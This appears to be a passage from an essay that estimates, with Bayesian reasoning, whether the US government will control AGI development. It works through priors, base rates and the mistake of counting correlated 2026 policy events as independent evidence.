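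For Aschenbrenner's own forecast, 0.8 is a better assumption than 0.3, because the period he forecast had only just begun when 2026 ended. Doubling the odds because of the interventions is probably too generous. An administration worried about hacking would have had good reason to test and delay models whether or not it later wanted to direct research. The September accord also suggests that the June controls were not the start of a steady escalation. A ratio only slightly above one seems more reasonable, and would leave the late-start estimate not far above 30%.

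The prior matters as much as the evidence. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?* examines a similar set of past technologies and finds that the government solely or jointly controlled the development of 7.7 out of 27.5, or 28%. The counts are fractional because several kinds of organisation developed some of the technologies. The workshop's historical data gave 59%. Starting from 59%, the lack of a visible project lowers the probability to 54% if a project would start late, or to 31% if it would involve long preparation. The paper that gives 28% describes such a base rate as not very useful by itself, and the gap between 28% and 59% shows why.

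### Events with a common cause

Multiplying the odds once for each event of 2026 would overstate the events' combined weight. The June testing order, the Fable 5 controls, the delay of GPT-5.6 and the August framework all look like signs of growing federal control. If each doubled the odds, together they would multiply them by 16 and raise the late-start estimate from 30% to 87%.

That calculation would be wrong because the four events are not independent. They all followed from alarm about the hacking abilities Mythos had revealed, and many of the same officials handled them. Once Lutnick shut down Fable 5, it was no great surprise that the White House also wanted to delay a similar model from OpenAI.

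The correct method is to estimate how likely each event was given the ones before it. Suppose the Fable 5 controls double the odds. After them, the delay of GPT-5.6 might have had a probability of 0.6 if a project is coming and 0.5 if none is, so it multiplies the odds by only 1.2. Together, the two events raise the late-start estimate from 30% to about 50%. Counting each as a full doubling would raise it to 63%.

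Critics of the forecast can make the same error of counting related decisions as independent evidence. Trump revoked Biden's order, published a deregulatory plan, advised Congress against a new regulator and approved chip sales to the Gulf. If each of these halved the odds, the late-start estimate would fall from 30% to about 3%. But they are largely the choices of one administration that wanted American companies to grow fast. Anyone who knew that in January 2025 could have predicted most of these decisions.

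A prior can also already reflect the evidence. Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance of federal control before 2029 on a question that opened in June 2025, so they already knew that Trump had revoked Biden's order. If 20% is used as the prior because this question is closer to Aschenbrenner's deadline than the workshop's, only events after the forecasters answered should change it. Applying the ratio for long preparation would cut it to 7%, but would count twice any quiet months the forecasters already knew about.
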